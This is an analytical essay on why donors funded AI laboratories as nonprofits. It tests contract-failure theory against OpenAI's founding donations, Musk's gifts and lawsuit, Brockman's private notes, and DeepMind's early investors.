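One substantial study covered nearly 500,000 people at 429 firms and found better financial results where the firm had a clear and authentic purpose. But those results included stock performance, so the study cannot test organizations that have no stock. It also measured financial performance, whereas a donor wants to know whether an organization kept its word.

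Hwang and Lund's main example of staff enforcing a purpose is OpenAI. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, about 730 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. He returned. Hwang and Lund think the directors acted largely out of wounded pride, and treat the letter as a case of employees protecting the mission from a misguided board.

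A donor could reasonably read the same events the other way. The board had the legal duty to the mission, and the staff overruled it. Hwang and Lund note that OpenAI's structure allowed it to give employees equity awards, so the staff who signed the letter may have had money at stake as well as principles. One director said that even destroying the company could be consistent with the mission, while the staff who signed the letter accused the board of undermining it. Hwang and Lund also say that a purpose has to be specific to give any direction, and "benefits humanity" is very vague.

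They call OpenAI a nonprofit enterprise because the nonprofit's board governed the business, and Microsoft, its largest outside investor, had no formal power to change that. They include Anthropic because of its trust. A summary of their theory on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) listed "OpenAI (for now)", since the company had announced that it would move to a for-profit structure. OpenAI would probably still qualify today, because their definition covers a nonprofit that controls a company while owning only a minority of it, and sets no limit on how much profit may go to the other owners.

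Hwang and Lund acknowledge that shareholders can unsettle such arrangements even with few votes. The French food company Danone had adopted a legal form similar to the PBC, and its bylaws limited any one shareholder's votes to 6 percent of the shares. In 2021 a hedge fund with a small stake campaigned against Danone's environmentally minded chief executive, who stepped down. Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board for its social mission when Unilever bought it in 2000, and by 2022 that board was suing Unilever. These cases are a caution for any funder who relies on purpose to protect a company with shareholders.

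### When the donor is the one to worry about

Contract-failure theory is about protecting donors, but Hwang and Lund point out that an organization sometimes needs protection from its donors. They call the harm donors do "donor principal costs". Some of it comes from honest mistakes by donors who know less than the managers, and some from donors with interests of their own. The University of Alabama returned $21.5 million to its largest donor in 2019 and took his name off its law school, after disputes in which he had apparently written to the dean about hiring and asked to sit in on classes.

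Hwang and Lund's example from AI is Musk. By their account, he gave OpenAI about $45 million, promised in 2015 to cover whatever it could not raise elsewhere, and by 2018 was arguing that its best course was to sell itself to Tesla, his car company. OpenAI refused, and he left the board and later sued. They allow that he may have been holding the laboratory to its mission and that he may have wanted its technology for his other companies.

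If the less flattering account is right, Musk's presence protected the smaller donors less than it seemed to. Fama and Jensen expected large donors on a board to guard everyone's gifts. But a donor whose business could use the laboratory's work has a reason to steer the laboratory as well as monitor it. The nondistribution constraint would not stop him from openly arguing for a merger.

Donors can also monitor nonprofits, the role Fama and Jensen gave them. Kiva is a nonprofit website through which people lend small sums to entrepreneurs in poor communities. In 2021 some of its lenders went on strike over executive pay, unclear interest rates and what they saw as a growing focus on returns. Kiva responded by changing its website and publishing more detailed reports. The strikers had more leverage than donors who have already given their money, because Kiva needed them to keep lending.

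### Tests on customers

Most empirical work on nonprofits' trustworthiness concerns people who buy services. Malani and David (2008) reasoned that if nonprofit status persuades customers that a service is good, nonprofits should mention it in their advertising. They examined whether nonprofits did so. Hwang and Lund describe the result as evidence against the idea that the status signals quality. But a hospital might leave out its status because local people already know it. Hwang and Lund also doubt that patients care much about nonprofit status. They expect people to choose a hospital for its location, its doctors and the insurance it accepts.

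Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025), whom Hwang and Lund quote, found that 0.9 percent of American for-profit hospitals close each year, and that the rate for nonprofits is 0.7 percentage points lower, or about 0.2 percent. The for-profits were especially likely to close after poor financial results. This is good evidence that nonprofit hospitals last longer, which people who live near one may value. It is weak evidence of honesty, because an organization with no shareholders can keep going for years whether or not it treats its patients well.

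Studies of hospitals that change owners are more relevant. Hwang and Lund cite a 2023 Harvard Medical School report on research that found patients were more likely to suffer various harms after private equity investors bought their hospital. This finding concerns the quality of care, but it does not isolate the effect of the ban on distributing profits, because private equity is only one kind of for-profit owner.

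None of these tests says much about an AI laboratory's donors, who do not receive the service themselves.

### What is known about donors

There is much less evidence on donors. Harris, Petrovits and Yetman (2015), one of the studies that Hwang and Lund cite, used American nonprofits' annual tax returns. They found that organizations with better governance, and those that disclosed it, later received more donations. This suggests some donors notice safeguards, although well-run charities may also raise more money because they are better at asking for it.

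Galle (2017) found that where donors had the right to sue, nonprofits spent a smaller share of their money on overhead and paid their managers less. If the ban on distributing profits were enough to keep managers honest, the right to sue should have made little difference.

Both studies compare nonprofits with other nonprofits, so they can show that donors benefit from good governance and enforcement, but not whether donors would have trusted a company less.

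Opinion polls offer a loose comparison of trust in nonprofits and business. Gallup has asked Americans since 1973 how much confidence they have in various institutions. Vital City reports that higher education, medicine and religion, where nonprofits play large roles, have consistently ranked high, while business has regularly ranked near the bottom. But people may trust doctors and clergy for reasons unrelated to whether an institution can distribute profits to owners, and some of those doctors work at for-profit companies.

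Even clear evidence that donors prefer nonprofits would not show why. Ellman suspected that many people dislike the idea of anyone profiting from charity, and would object even if they could see exactly what their gift had achieved. The tax deduction gives donors another reason to prefer nonprofits. To separate these motives from reassurance about how the gift will be used, a researcher would have to offer donors a choice between a nonprofit and a company running the same project with the same tax treatment, and ask those who preferred the nonprofit what they thought it protected them from.

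An experiment like that on ordinary donors might still be weak evidence about the people who funded the first AI laboratories. They were few and mostly very rich, and several knew the founders personally. What they wrote to the founders and the terms of their gifts are better evidence of what reassured them than an average over thousands of ordinary donors.

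## What a funder of an AI lab can and cannot check

A gift to an AI laboratory pays for several things, some much easier to check than others. The table applies Hansmann's conditions to five of them. The answers are inferences from his theory, which he never applied to AI.

| What the gift pays for | Can an agreement specify it? | Can the donor see it? | Can the donor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
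| Papers and released code | Yes | Yes | Largely, by stopping payment |
| Hiring good researchers | Yes | Yes | Partly, since people can leave |
| Safety work | Only as a budget or a number of staff | The work, but hardly its effect | The budget only |
| Restraint in releasing systems | Hardly | Some delays, usually afterwards | Unlikely |
| Sharing the eventual benefits | Only in general terms | Not for many years | Only if someone can still sue |

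### From published papers to shared profits

Papers and code come closest to an ordinary purchase. A donor can ask a laboratory to release the code behind every paper within six months, look for it online, and withhold the next payment if it isn't there. But a donor who cares about humanity may not want the laboratory to publish everything. According to the court order on FindLaw, OpenAI's founders agreed to seek to open-source their technology and agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement". These aims conflict when a system is dangerous. If the system is also valuable, a donor can see that the laboratory has withheld it but can't tell whether the reason was to prevent harm or to sell access.

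Donors can also check whom a laboratory hires and make a gift depend on it. The same order describes a donor who endowed a chair in cardiothoracic surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), with the money to move to another medical school if UCLA broke the gift's conditions. The donor sued over UCLA's failure to appoint a qualified person, and a California court let the case proceed. A judge can compare a surgeon's record with the terms of a gift, but would find it much harder to decide whether a researcher had made AI safer.

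Safety work is difficult to judge even for an expert. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, has spent years funding work on the dangers of AI. In a 2019 interview with Palladium (*‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*), he vouched for the safety researchers at OpenAI and the London lab DeepMind because he talked to them a lot. He would not vouch for how well the two organizations would use their work, though he thought OpenAI was much better placed because concern about safety had shaped it from the start. By 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety, according to people who spoke to Semafor (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, 2023). Tallinn may have misjudged OpenAI in 2019, or it may have changed afterwards, but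 either way he had not been able to tell from knowing the safety staff how the organization would turn out.

He later told the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold that nearly every advance in safety soon helps to make AI more capable, because people who understand a system better can also make it stronger or cheaper to run. A donor could therefore confirm from the invoices that the whole gift went to safety research and still not know whether it had made the world safer.

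Restraint in releasing systems is harder still to check, because the important decisions come after the gift. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released its chatbot Claude much earlier but had waited because of safety concerns. A well-placed investor can learn of such a delay, but one delay is weak evidence about the next decision, when a rival may be closer behind. AI companies seem to have been fairly cautious about new releases until OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. According to a book review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, OpenAI did so hastily, in response to a false rumor that Anthropic was about to release something similar. A funder drafting a gift agreement in 2016 could not have written a clause for that situation.

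A promise to share the benefits of AI is the hardest to write into a contract. If a donor asked for half of all future profits to go to the world's poor, a laboratory with no product would have no profits to divide, and it may later make its money through a company that did not exist when the donor gave. The parties would also have to agree on whether cheap access to a chatbot counts as sharing, and on how much profit the laboratory may reinvest before it has to give anything away. By the time there were profits to share, the laboratory would have long since spent the gift, so the donor could not withhold it.

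### What ten quiet years would tell a donor

As with CARE, most of the people who benefit from the harder items in the table do not pay for them. Some can report back, because users of a free chatbot complain about bad answers and donors can read the complaints. But users cannot report how close the laboratory came to releasing something dangerous.

Safety is also a public good, like the radio station's broadcasts, but a donor to the station can hear the programs. A donor who funds safety mostly hopes to prevent harm, and the absence of harm doesn't show that the donation helped, because there might have been none without it.

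Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of four laboratories independently has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster over ten years, and that a gift may halve the risk at one of them. If the gift works, the chance of at least one disaster falls from about 7.8 percent to 6.8 percent, which would be an excellent use of the money. But the chance of ten years without a disaster is about 92 percent if the gift fails and about 93 percent if it works. A donor who initially gave the gift a 50 percent chance of working would raise that to only about 50.3 percent after ten years without a disaster.

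The donor would learn more from a disaster at the lab they funded, but by then it would be too late to help. Near misses and outside tests of the lab's systems could provide more useful evidence, though the donor would often depend on the lab to disclose near misses.

### Donors who can ask questions

Hansmann's theory assumes that donors are far from the work and have little bargaining power. The funders of the first AI labs, however, could ask for quarterly reports, a board seat or a written condition, and several understood the field well enough to use them. They may not have needed the nonprofit form for much of what they paid for.

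Donors can also pay in installments. Musk gave OpenAI $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and in September 2017 he threatened to stop. A donor who pays this way can respond quickly to problems that become visible within a few months. Installments are less useful for enforcing promises about the distant future, because the laboratory may have found richer backers by the time it has to keep those promises.

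A funder who is close to the founders cannot be sure of their plans either. Musk was OpenAI's co-chair, and in September 2017 Altman and Brockman assured him that they wanted to keep the nonprofit. That November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". Musk learned of these notes only years later, through his lawsuit.

Laboratories also have reasons to limit what funders see. The funders best able to understand a laboratory's work may also be the best able to compete with it. Mallaby describes how Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, heard DeepMind's plans, and then backed OpenAI as a rival. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, felt that they had double-crossed him.

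Another objection, which applies to small and large donors alike, is that the ban on distributing profits addresses greed but not the harm a laboratory can do through ambition or error. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the founder knows what good work would be and only needs a reason to do it. The founders of an AI laboratory may misjudge how dangerous a system is, and they would make the same mistake whether or not they could keep the profits.

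Ambition may be worse, because the ban doesn't remove its rewards. In an exchange Mallaby recounts, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton admitted that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Being first to build a powerful system brings fame and influence, which are perquisites in Hansmann's sense. A founder who isn't allowed to keep the money might even spend more of it on building the system first.

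A donor who has expertise and is close to the lab can check much of its work without relying on its nonprofit form, but nobody can check its promises about the distant future very well. The ban on distributing profits removes one motive for breaking those promises. This helps somewhat if the donor fears that the founders will get rich, but does little if the donor fears that they will be reckless.

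### The worried investors in DeepMind

Some people who feared AI funded a company rather than a nonprofit. Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010 as an ordinary company, and several of its early backers bought shares although they thought its technology might be dangerous.

In 2014, a few months after Google bought DeepMind, Musk told CNBC that he had not made his investment for profit. According to Fortune (2017), he said he liked "to just keep an eye on what's going on" in AI, so by this account he was buying information.

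Tallinn's motives are better documented. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* traces his worry to essays by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which he began reading in 2007, before DeepMind existed. He told Hsu that he invests in AI companies to have a voice in them and to displace investors who do not care about the danger. He also tries not to speed the companies up, so he keeps his stakes small. In a correction posted under *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that his fund had missed DeepMind's first round, joined the next two, and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. He was also a director, according to his profile at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

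Both men described these motives after the fact, and an investor who fears AI has a reason to play down the money. But Tallinn's other spending fits his account. Besides buying shares in a company that might create dangerous AI, he donated to groups that studied the danger. By 2018 he had given more than $600,000 to Yudkowsky's institute and more than $310,000 to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and had put nearly $200,000 into starting a similar center at Cambridge.

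Some of what these investors wanted is easier to check than the rest. An investor knows whether the company answers questions, and a director knows whether the other directors listen. It is much harder to confirm that an investment kept out a careless investor's money. Like the radio donor, Tallinn could not easily tell what difference his money made. If his fund had stayed away, a careless investor might have bought the same shares, but DeepMind might also have raised less money and grown more slowly.

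None of this required a ban on distributing profits. Shareholders got some information and possibly a say, neither of which an ordinary gift guarantees. This fits Ellman's view that some patrons need a say more than they need the ban. It is also a problem for any simple version of contract-failure theory, which predicts that people so worried about a laboratory's conduct would insist on a nonprofit.

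They turned out to have little influence. By Mallaby's account, DeepMind was short of money after the investor Peter Thiel declined to put in more in late 2012. Google bought it for $600 million in January 2014, and Thiel and other early investors made a return of 5,000 percent, according to the article *DeepMind and Google*. Musk had tried to buy the company himself and disliked the sale to Google, but he may have helped bring it about by boasting of his investment to Google's co-founder Larry Page.

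Facebook would have paid the founders more, but Hassabis rejected its offer because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Founders of a for-profit can therefore give up money for the sake of the work, as Glaeser and Shleifer's model allows when founders have strong enough consciences.

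Hassabis also spent much of 2013 negotiating terms meant to preserve DeepMind's independence. By his account, as reported in Transformer, the agreement with Google restricted how others could use DeepMind's technology. Yet in spring 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Nolan 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). An employee who had campaigned against the deal resigned and wrote in Transformer that DeepMind was a failed experiment in responsible corporate governance. The early investors had sold their shares twelve years earlier and no longer had a vote or board seat they could use to object.

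A nonprofit DeepMind could not have paid its backers a 5,000 percent return, but it would still have needed computers and might have had to accept a large company's terms to get them. Tallinn came to think his strategy had failed. He told Semafor in 2023 that he was disappointed in Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded, which had not signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research.

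### Other reasons to choose a nonprofit

If some worried funders were content with shares, those who gave to a nonprofit may have had reasons other than reassurance. Moran Ofir and Ronit Levine-Schnur argue in *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that the nonprofit part of a lab like OpenAI brings tax advantages, a better reputation and lighter regulatory scrutiny. Recruitment may be another reason, as Shaviro's work suggests.

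Tax can explain why a donor prefers a charity to a company, but not why the donor gives at all, since a deduction for a cash gift returns only part of the money. Musk's early gifts went through YC.org, an existing charity, while OpenAI waited for its own tax exemption. That fits the tax explanation, although he used this route on OpenAI's instructions. Better evidence of a donor's motives would be a gift of the same amount made without a deduction, or a refusal to make an equally deductible gift because the recipient could later convert to a for-profit. A donor who cared only about tax would have little reason to mind what the lab became once the deduction was secure.

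Recruitment and public image are mainly founders' reasons for choosing the nonprofit form, and they are hard to separate. In early 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would try to remain a nonprofit because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground". The moral high ground can attract researchers, journalists and donors. If recruitment was the main reason, we would expect job candidates to have asked about the legal form, and some to have accepted lower pay because of it. If image was the main reason, we would expect the founders to have been happy to keep a nonprofit at the top while moving the valuable work into a company beneath it.

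Donors who relied on the ban on distributing profits should have asked different questions before they gave, such as what insiders could earn, who would own the technology, and whether the founders could convert the lab into a for-profit. They should also have given less once the answers got worse. Distant donors should have cared more about the lab's legal form than donors who could call the founders.

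There are probably too few donors for a statistical test to settle how much the nonprofit form mattered to them. The most useful evidence is letters and emails written before the donation, because by the time of a lawsuit it helps the donor to remember the nonprofit form as essential and the lab to remember it as incidental.

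## What OpenAI's founding donors relied on

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the lawsuit made public much of what he and the other founders wrote, including emails, while he was still funding the laboratory. The evidence about the other donors is mostly a list of names, some tax filings and a few scattered remarks.

### The billion dollars and what arrived

OpenAI launched on December 11, 2015 with a pledge of $1 billion. In its launch statement, OpenAI (2015) named the donors as Altman, Brockman, Musk, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Jessica Livingston, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator. It also listed Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology company Infosys, and YC Research, Y Combinator's nonprofit research arm. The founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the money in the next few years.

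Musk proposed the $1 billion figure. According to OpenAI (2024), which quotes his emails, Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever the others did not. *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026) reports that he agreed at the 2026 trial that he had said he would commit up to that amount.

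Much less arrived. These are the contributions that OpenAI's nonprofit declared in its tax filings, as collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*:

| Year | Contributions ($ million) | Running total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 47.0 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 96.9 |
| 2019 | 33.6 | 130.5 |
| 2020 | 2.7 | 133.2 |

About 13 cents of every promised dollar had arrived by the end of 2020. In 2021 the nonprofit declared contributions of $3,066.

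The gap between the pledge and the payments does not by itself show that donors lost faith, because the founders had said from the start that they would not need most of the money soon. But OpenAI did fall short in 2018, when it raised just under half of the $100 million it hoped for, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. The pledge is poor evidence of what donors relied on, and the payments are better, because nobody had to pay anything to appear on the list of donors and the headline number was chosen to impress.

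### How much Musk gave

Musk gave approximately $38 million, according to the court order on FindLaw. That includes $12.7 million for the rent on OpenAI's office from September 2016 to September 2020. The remaining amount, about $25 million, came as quarterly gifts of $5 million in 2016 and 2017. That makes five payments, which fits a deposition that put the last quarterly gift in May 2017.

Musk has given different totals for his donations. In 2023 he tweeted that the figure was about $100 million, as Fortune (2023) reported. On the witness stand he said that he had given $38 million "in strict monetary terms" and had also contributed his reputation and ideas, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

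Some reports put Musk's contributions at $44 million. This is close to OpenAI's March 2024 statement that it had raised "less than $45M" from Musk and more than $90 million from others. OpenAI gave that figure as a ceiling, not an itemized total, and published it before the two sides had exchanged evidence. The later court order does not explain why its own figure differs by about $6 million. Musk also bought Teslas for four employees, but their value is too small to account for the difference. The court's figure is safer because it separates the rent from the quarterly gifts and neither side disputed it.

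Most of the money reached OpenAI indirectly. The first gifts went through YC.org, and later ones through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor-advised fund is an account run by a charity, which legally owns the money while the donor recommends where it goes. Musk's agreements with these organizations stated that he gave up control of the money once he handed it over. This arrangement raises a legal question about his right to sue, and it also affects what we can infer from his choice of a nonprofit. Money in a donor-advised fund can go only to charitable purposes, so he could have recommended a charity other than OpenAI, but he could not have used the money to buy himself shares in a laboratory.

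### What the founders promised

The founders filed OpenAI's certificate of incorporation in Delaware three days before the launch, and OpenAI (2017) included it in its papers for California's charity registry. The certificate contained the promise that OpenAI was not "organized for the private gain of any person", which is close to a plain statement of the nondistribution constraint. In earlier discussions, the founders had also agreed that the technology "would be owned by the foundation".

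The promise to share the technology was weaker. The certificate committed OpenAI to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which gave the board wide discretion. In April 2020, while Musk was still paying the rent, OpenAI replaced "open source" with "distribute". Its lawyers noted the change in their motion for summary judgment against Musk's claims (OpenAI, 2025).

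In the launch statement, the founders described the laboratory as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". ABC News, in *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, found the same words in OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption. This promise differs slightly from a ban on distributing profits, because a nonprofit may need a return if its gifts run out, while a company with a patient owner may not. OpenAI could make the promise because donors were funding the laboratory, so the promise depended on the donors at least as much as it reassured them.

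The founders also seem to have written the statement for researchers. They said they believed the goal and the structure were right, and hoped this was what mattered most "to the best in the field". Those who had pledged money by then must have decided to do so before they could read the statement. In the copy that Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, posted the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk, the founders hope to spread AI as broadly "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits the word "safely".

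None of these documents limited pay. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, earned $1.9 million in 2016, about a sixth of OpenAI's spending that year. Musk and Altman took no salary as directors. A donor who read the tax filing would have known that employees could become wealthy working for the nonprofit.

### "Free funding for you to create a startup"

Musk lost patience on September 20, 2017, while the founders were discussing other structures that could raise more capital. He told the others to either do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they had made "a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup".

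Musk's concern about how his gifts would be used is the closest thing in the record to a direct test of Hansmann's theory. He feared that they would build something valuable that other people would own, a danger Fama and Jensen had described in general terms. He raised this concern in writing, years before any lawsuit, and made his funding conditional on its being addressed.

Altman answered the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent word through Shivon Zilis, Musk's employee and link to OpenAI, that he would also like to continue with it.

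Musk's next actions fit the theory less well. He had already skipped the $5 million payment due in August, and he did not resume those payments after the founders' replies. He went on paying only the rent. He testified that he had been "a little unsettled" but took the assurances at face value and gave more than $10 million afterwards, according to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle*. In a deposition, however, he said that he had started to suspect in 2017 that he "was being swindled". Both may be true, and a donor with mixed feelings might well cut his gifts without ending them. The rent may also be a weak sign of confidence, since people often keep paying for an office only because they have already agreed to.

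These assurances can explain only the gifts he made after receiving them. If those came to a little over $10 million, he had already given about $28 million, or nearly three quarters of his total. He must have based those earlier gifts on what he understood in 2015 and 2016.

### The company Musk wanted

A few weeks before he insisted on a nonprofit, Musk was helping to plan a company. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces notes of a September 2017 call in which he said they had to work out how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor". He had in mind a "B-corp", the founders' shorthand for a public benefit corporation, or an ordinary company. The nonprofit would still exist "in some form". He also said it was vital not to lose the "moral high ground", a phrase Brockman repeated to him four months later.

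OpenAI chose which notes to publish during a lawsuit, so they may be one-sided. But Musk's testimony agrees with them on the main point. He told the jury that the founders had considered giving him a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary and four of the twelve board seats, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have had one seat each. He expected his stake to shrink quickly as other investors joined. The talks broke down when his co-founders raised concerns about the plan. He described this as going back on their agreement, while OpenAI says they refused to give him absolute control.

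Musk withheld the August payment while the founders were discussing how to set up the for-profit he wanted. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, quotes an email in which Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's finances, wrote that the funding was on hold until the founders "came to terms on the right path moving forward". Musk went on withholding money while he demanded a nonprofit. In both cases, this gave him leverage over the other founders.

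After the September email, Musk wanted more than a nonprofit. By OpenAI's account, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that a commitment would involve two more board seats for Musk, a promise not to quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit each other's colleagues. They never accepted. If the ban on distributing profits had reassured Musk, he would not have needed the board seats. Ellman's view that some large patrons need a say more than they need the ban fits these terms better than Hansmann's theory does.

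Musk did not stay attached to the nonprofit either. OpenAI says he told the founders a few weeks later that it was a happy accident the for-profit had failed, because it could never have raised enough money. In January 2018, also by OpenAI's account, he briefly supported a $10 billion sale of digital tokens that would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. In early February he forwarded an email suggesting that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", and called it "exactly right". Tesla has public shareholders, so joining it would have exposed the other donors' gifts to the same kind of claim he had complained about in September.

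I think Musk's positions are consistent with caring about the ban on distributing profits, because someone who owns and controls a company does not need protection from its owner. He needed the ban in a laboratory that Altman and Brockman might turn into their own, but not in a company where he held the majority. At the trial he said that he had nothing against for-profit AI companies, but objected to turning a nonprofit into one.

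Contract-failure theory predicts this pattern, but so does the simpler explanation that Musk did not want rivals to get rich at his expense. The September email fits both. We could tell them apart only if he had objected to a plan that enriched nobody he disliked, and the record contains no such case.

### What Brockman wrote in private

Brockman's private notes from the same autumn show how unreliable the assurances were. In September 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On November 6, after talking with Sutskever, he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp". He did not want to tell Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were setting up a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie".

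OpenAI argues that Musk's lawyers quoted these lines out of context. In OpenAI's fuller version of the notes, Brockman was deciding whether to accept Musk's terms and worried about accepting them and then breaking them. He drafted a more candid statement saying that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. His list of options put a b-corp first, a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding" second, and quitting third. The context makes him look less deceitful, but it doesn't make the nonprofit any more secure, because on either reading one of the two people who had just reassured Musk ranked it second.

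The notes are also evidence of what Musk relied on, because they record what Brockman, a co-founder, thought mattered to Musk. Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that converting without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Brockman had no reason to flatter Musk in a private note, so he presumably believed that Musk cared about the nonprofit, or at least about his place in it.

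His conscience and the prospect of "a very nasty fight" seem to have held Brockman back. In the passages either side has published, he did not write that the law would stop them. Glaeser and Shleifer had warned that the ban on distributing profits gives little protection if the founder can convert the nonprofit to a for-profit, and Brockman treated conversion as unpleasant but possible. In 2017 the others still hoped Musk would pay, which protected him much better than the legal form did.

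According to Brockman's record of the November meeting, Musk complained about other donors. He said he had not expected to supply 70 percent of the cash, and that "all these names on the website" had given nothing. His gifts make up about 60 percent of all contributions in the 2016 and 2017 filings, and that total may include non-cash gifts, so his figure is roughly plausible. He also predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they heard that OpenAI needed $10 billion. As with listener-supported radio, being a nonprofit did not get other people to give.

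### Gifts without written conditions

Musk told the court that his gifts came with two terms, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the gifts were for general purposes. They pointed out that OpenAI had reported no restricted donations in its tax filings and audited accounts, and that Musk had access to these documents and did not object. The judge found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question to a trial.

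At the trial, Musk conceded that no contract set the terms of his gifts. He said he had relied on his understanding of the mission and a review of the corporate charter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he said. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury in her closing argument that no documents supported his story, and that the jury sided with Altman. The verdict does not settle what Musk believed when he gave, because a verdict can depend on many points of law.

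The missing contract is weaker evidence against Hansmann than it may seem, because by his reasoning we would expect a donor who relies on the legal form to have nothing else in writing. Musk's remark on the witness stand nearly summarizes that idea, but he had an interest in making it. He was seeking as much as $134 billion in damages, and his case depended on his having relied on the nonprofit.

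A donor who trusted his co-founders, or who expected to run the lab himself, would also have left no contract. Unlike the small donors Hansmann had in mind, Musk could have asked for one. He supplied more than half of the money, had lawyers, and was willing to give specific instructions, as when he named the four employees who were to receive the Teslas. As co-chair, he may also have expected to deal with problems as they came up.

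Musk's payments after 2018 also suggest that the ban on distributing profits was not his main reason for giving. In August 2018, six months after he left the board, Altman sent him draft terms for a for-profit arm, and Musk did not reply. When OpenAI announced the capped-profit company in March 2019, he asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it. He then paid the rent for another eighteen months. Musk says that OpenAI hid how much had changed, and Altman did tell him that investors "should never expect a profit". But if the ban had been his main reason for giving, he would surely have asked what the investors were going to get.

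### The other founding donors

The record contains almost nothing about why the other people on the 2015 list gave. The launch statement gives only a collective rationale. Neither the court order nor OpenAI's published accounts of the dispute quote Hoffman, Livingston or Thiel on their reasons. Some donors' actions reveal a little more.

Hoffman covered salaries and running costs when Musk withheld his money, and his foundation was among the main donors in 2018. A year later he helped lead the first round of investment in the capped-profit company. He was evidently willing to fund OpenAI with or without the full nondistribution constraint. The constraint may still have mattered to him as a donor, since a donor, unlike an investor, gets nothing back.

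Altman supported the laboratory partly with a $10 million loan, which OpenAI listed in its application for tax exemption. A lender relies on an ordinary contract for repayment. OpenAI's total liabilities were below $100,000 at the end of 2016, so it apparently no longer owed him the money. He does not seem to have felt strongly about the nonprofit either. In the notes of November 6, about seven weeks after his enthusiastic email to Musk, he told Brockman and Sutskever that if they were not going to be happy with it, they should work out the b-corp. Brockman, whose preference is already clear, was also on the list of donors.

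The companies had commercial reasons to help. Microsoft was not among the original donors, but in 2016 it gave OpenAI discounted computing power in exchange for being named as a sponsor. Microsoft could check whether its name was on the website, so this was closer to a purchase than a gift. Amazon Web Services also sells computing power and may have had similar motives, but these records contain no statement from it.

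The 2018 donors also included Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and its support belongs with that of the effective-altruist funders. Fidelity Charitable, which runs donor-advised funds, is also on the public list. It is the legal donor, but somebody else recommended the gift, so the list does not show whose reasons were behind that gift.

In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues: "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could become a closed, for-profit one. Scott had no stake in the later lawsuit when he wrote this, and he thought donors would obviously mind. But he was guessing about their motives, and he seems to have been as struck by the loss of openness as by the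 profits.

### Whether the ban caused the giving

If the constraint caused the gifts, the donors would have given less, or nothing, to a similar laboratory without it. There is a fair amount of evidence about Musk. He had already invested in DeepMind, an ordinary company, and in 2017 he was ready to back a for-profit OpenAI if he could control it. His stated aim in 2015 was to create a counterweight to Google, which a company could also have been. So he would quite possibly have funded an AI laboratory whatever its legal form, though he would have wanted shares if it were a company.

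It is much harder to believe that Musk would have given $38 million to a company that belonged to Altman and Brockman. The September 2017 email is good evidence for this narrower point, and it predates the lawsuit by seven years. The nondistribution constraint probably explains why he made a gift, but it does not explain well why he supported the laboratory at all or why he chose these founders.

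OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that its founders chose a charity because they believed it would be the most effective vehicle for the mission. OpenAI made this statement ten years after the founding, in defense of its restructuring, and the statement concerns the founders' reasons more than the donors'. Musk accounts for about 29 percent of the contributions up to 2020. There is no direct evidence that the donors of most of the other $95 million considered the ban on distributing profits when they gave.

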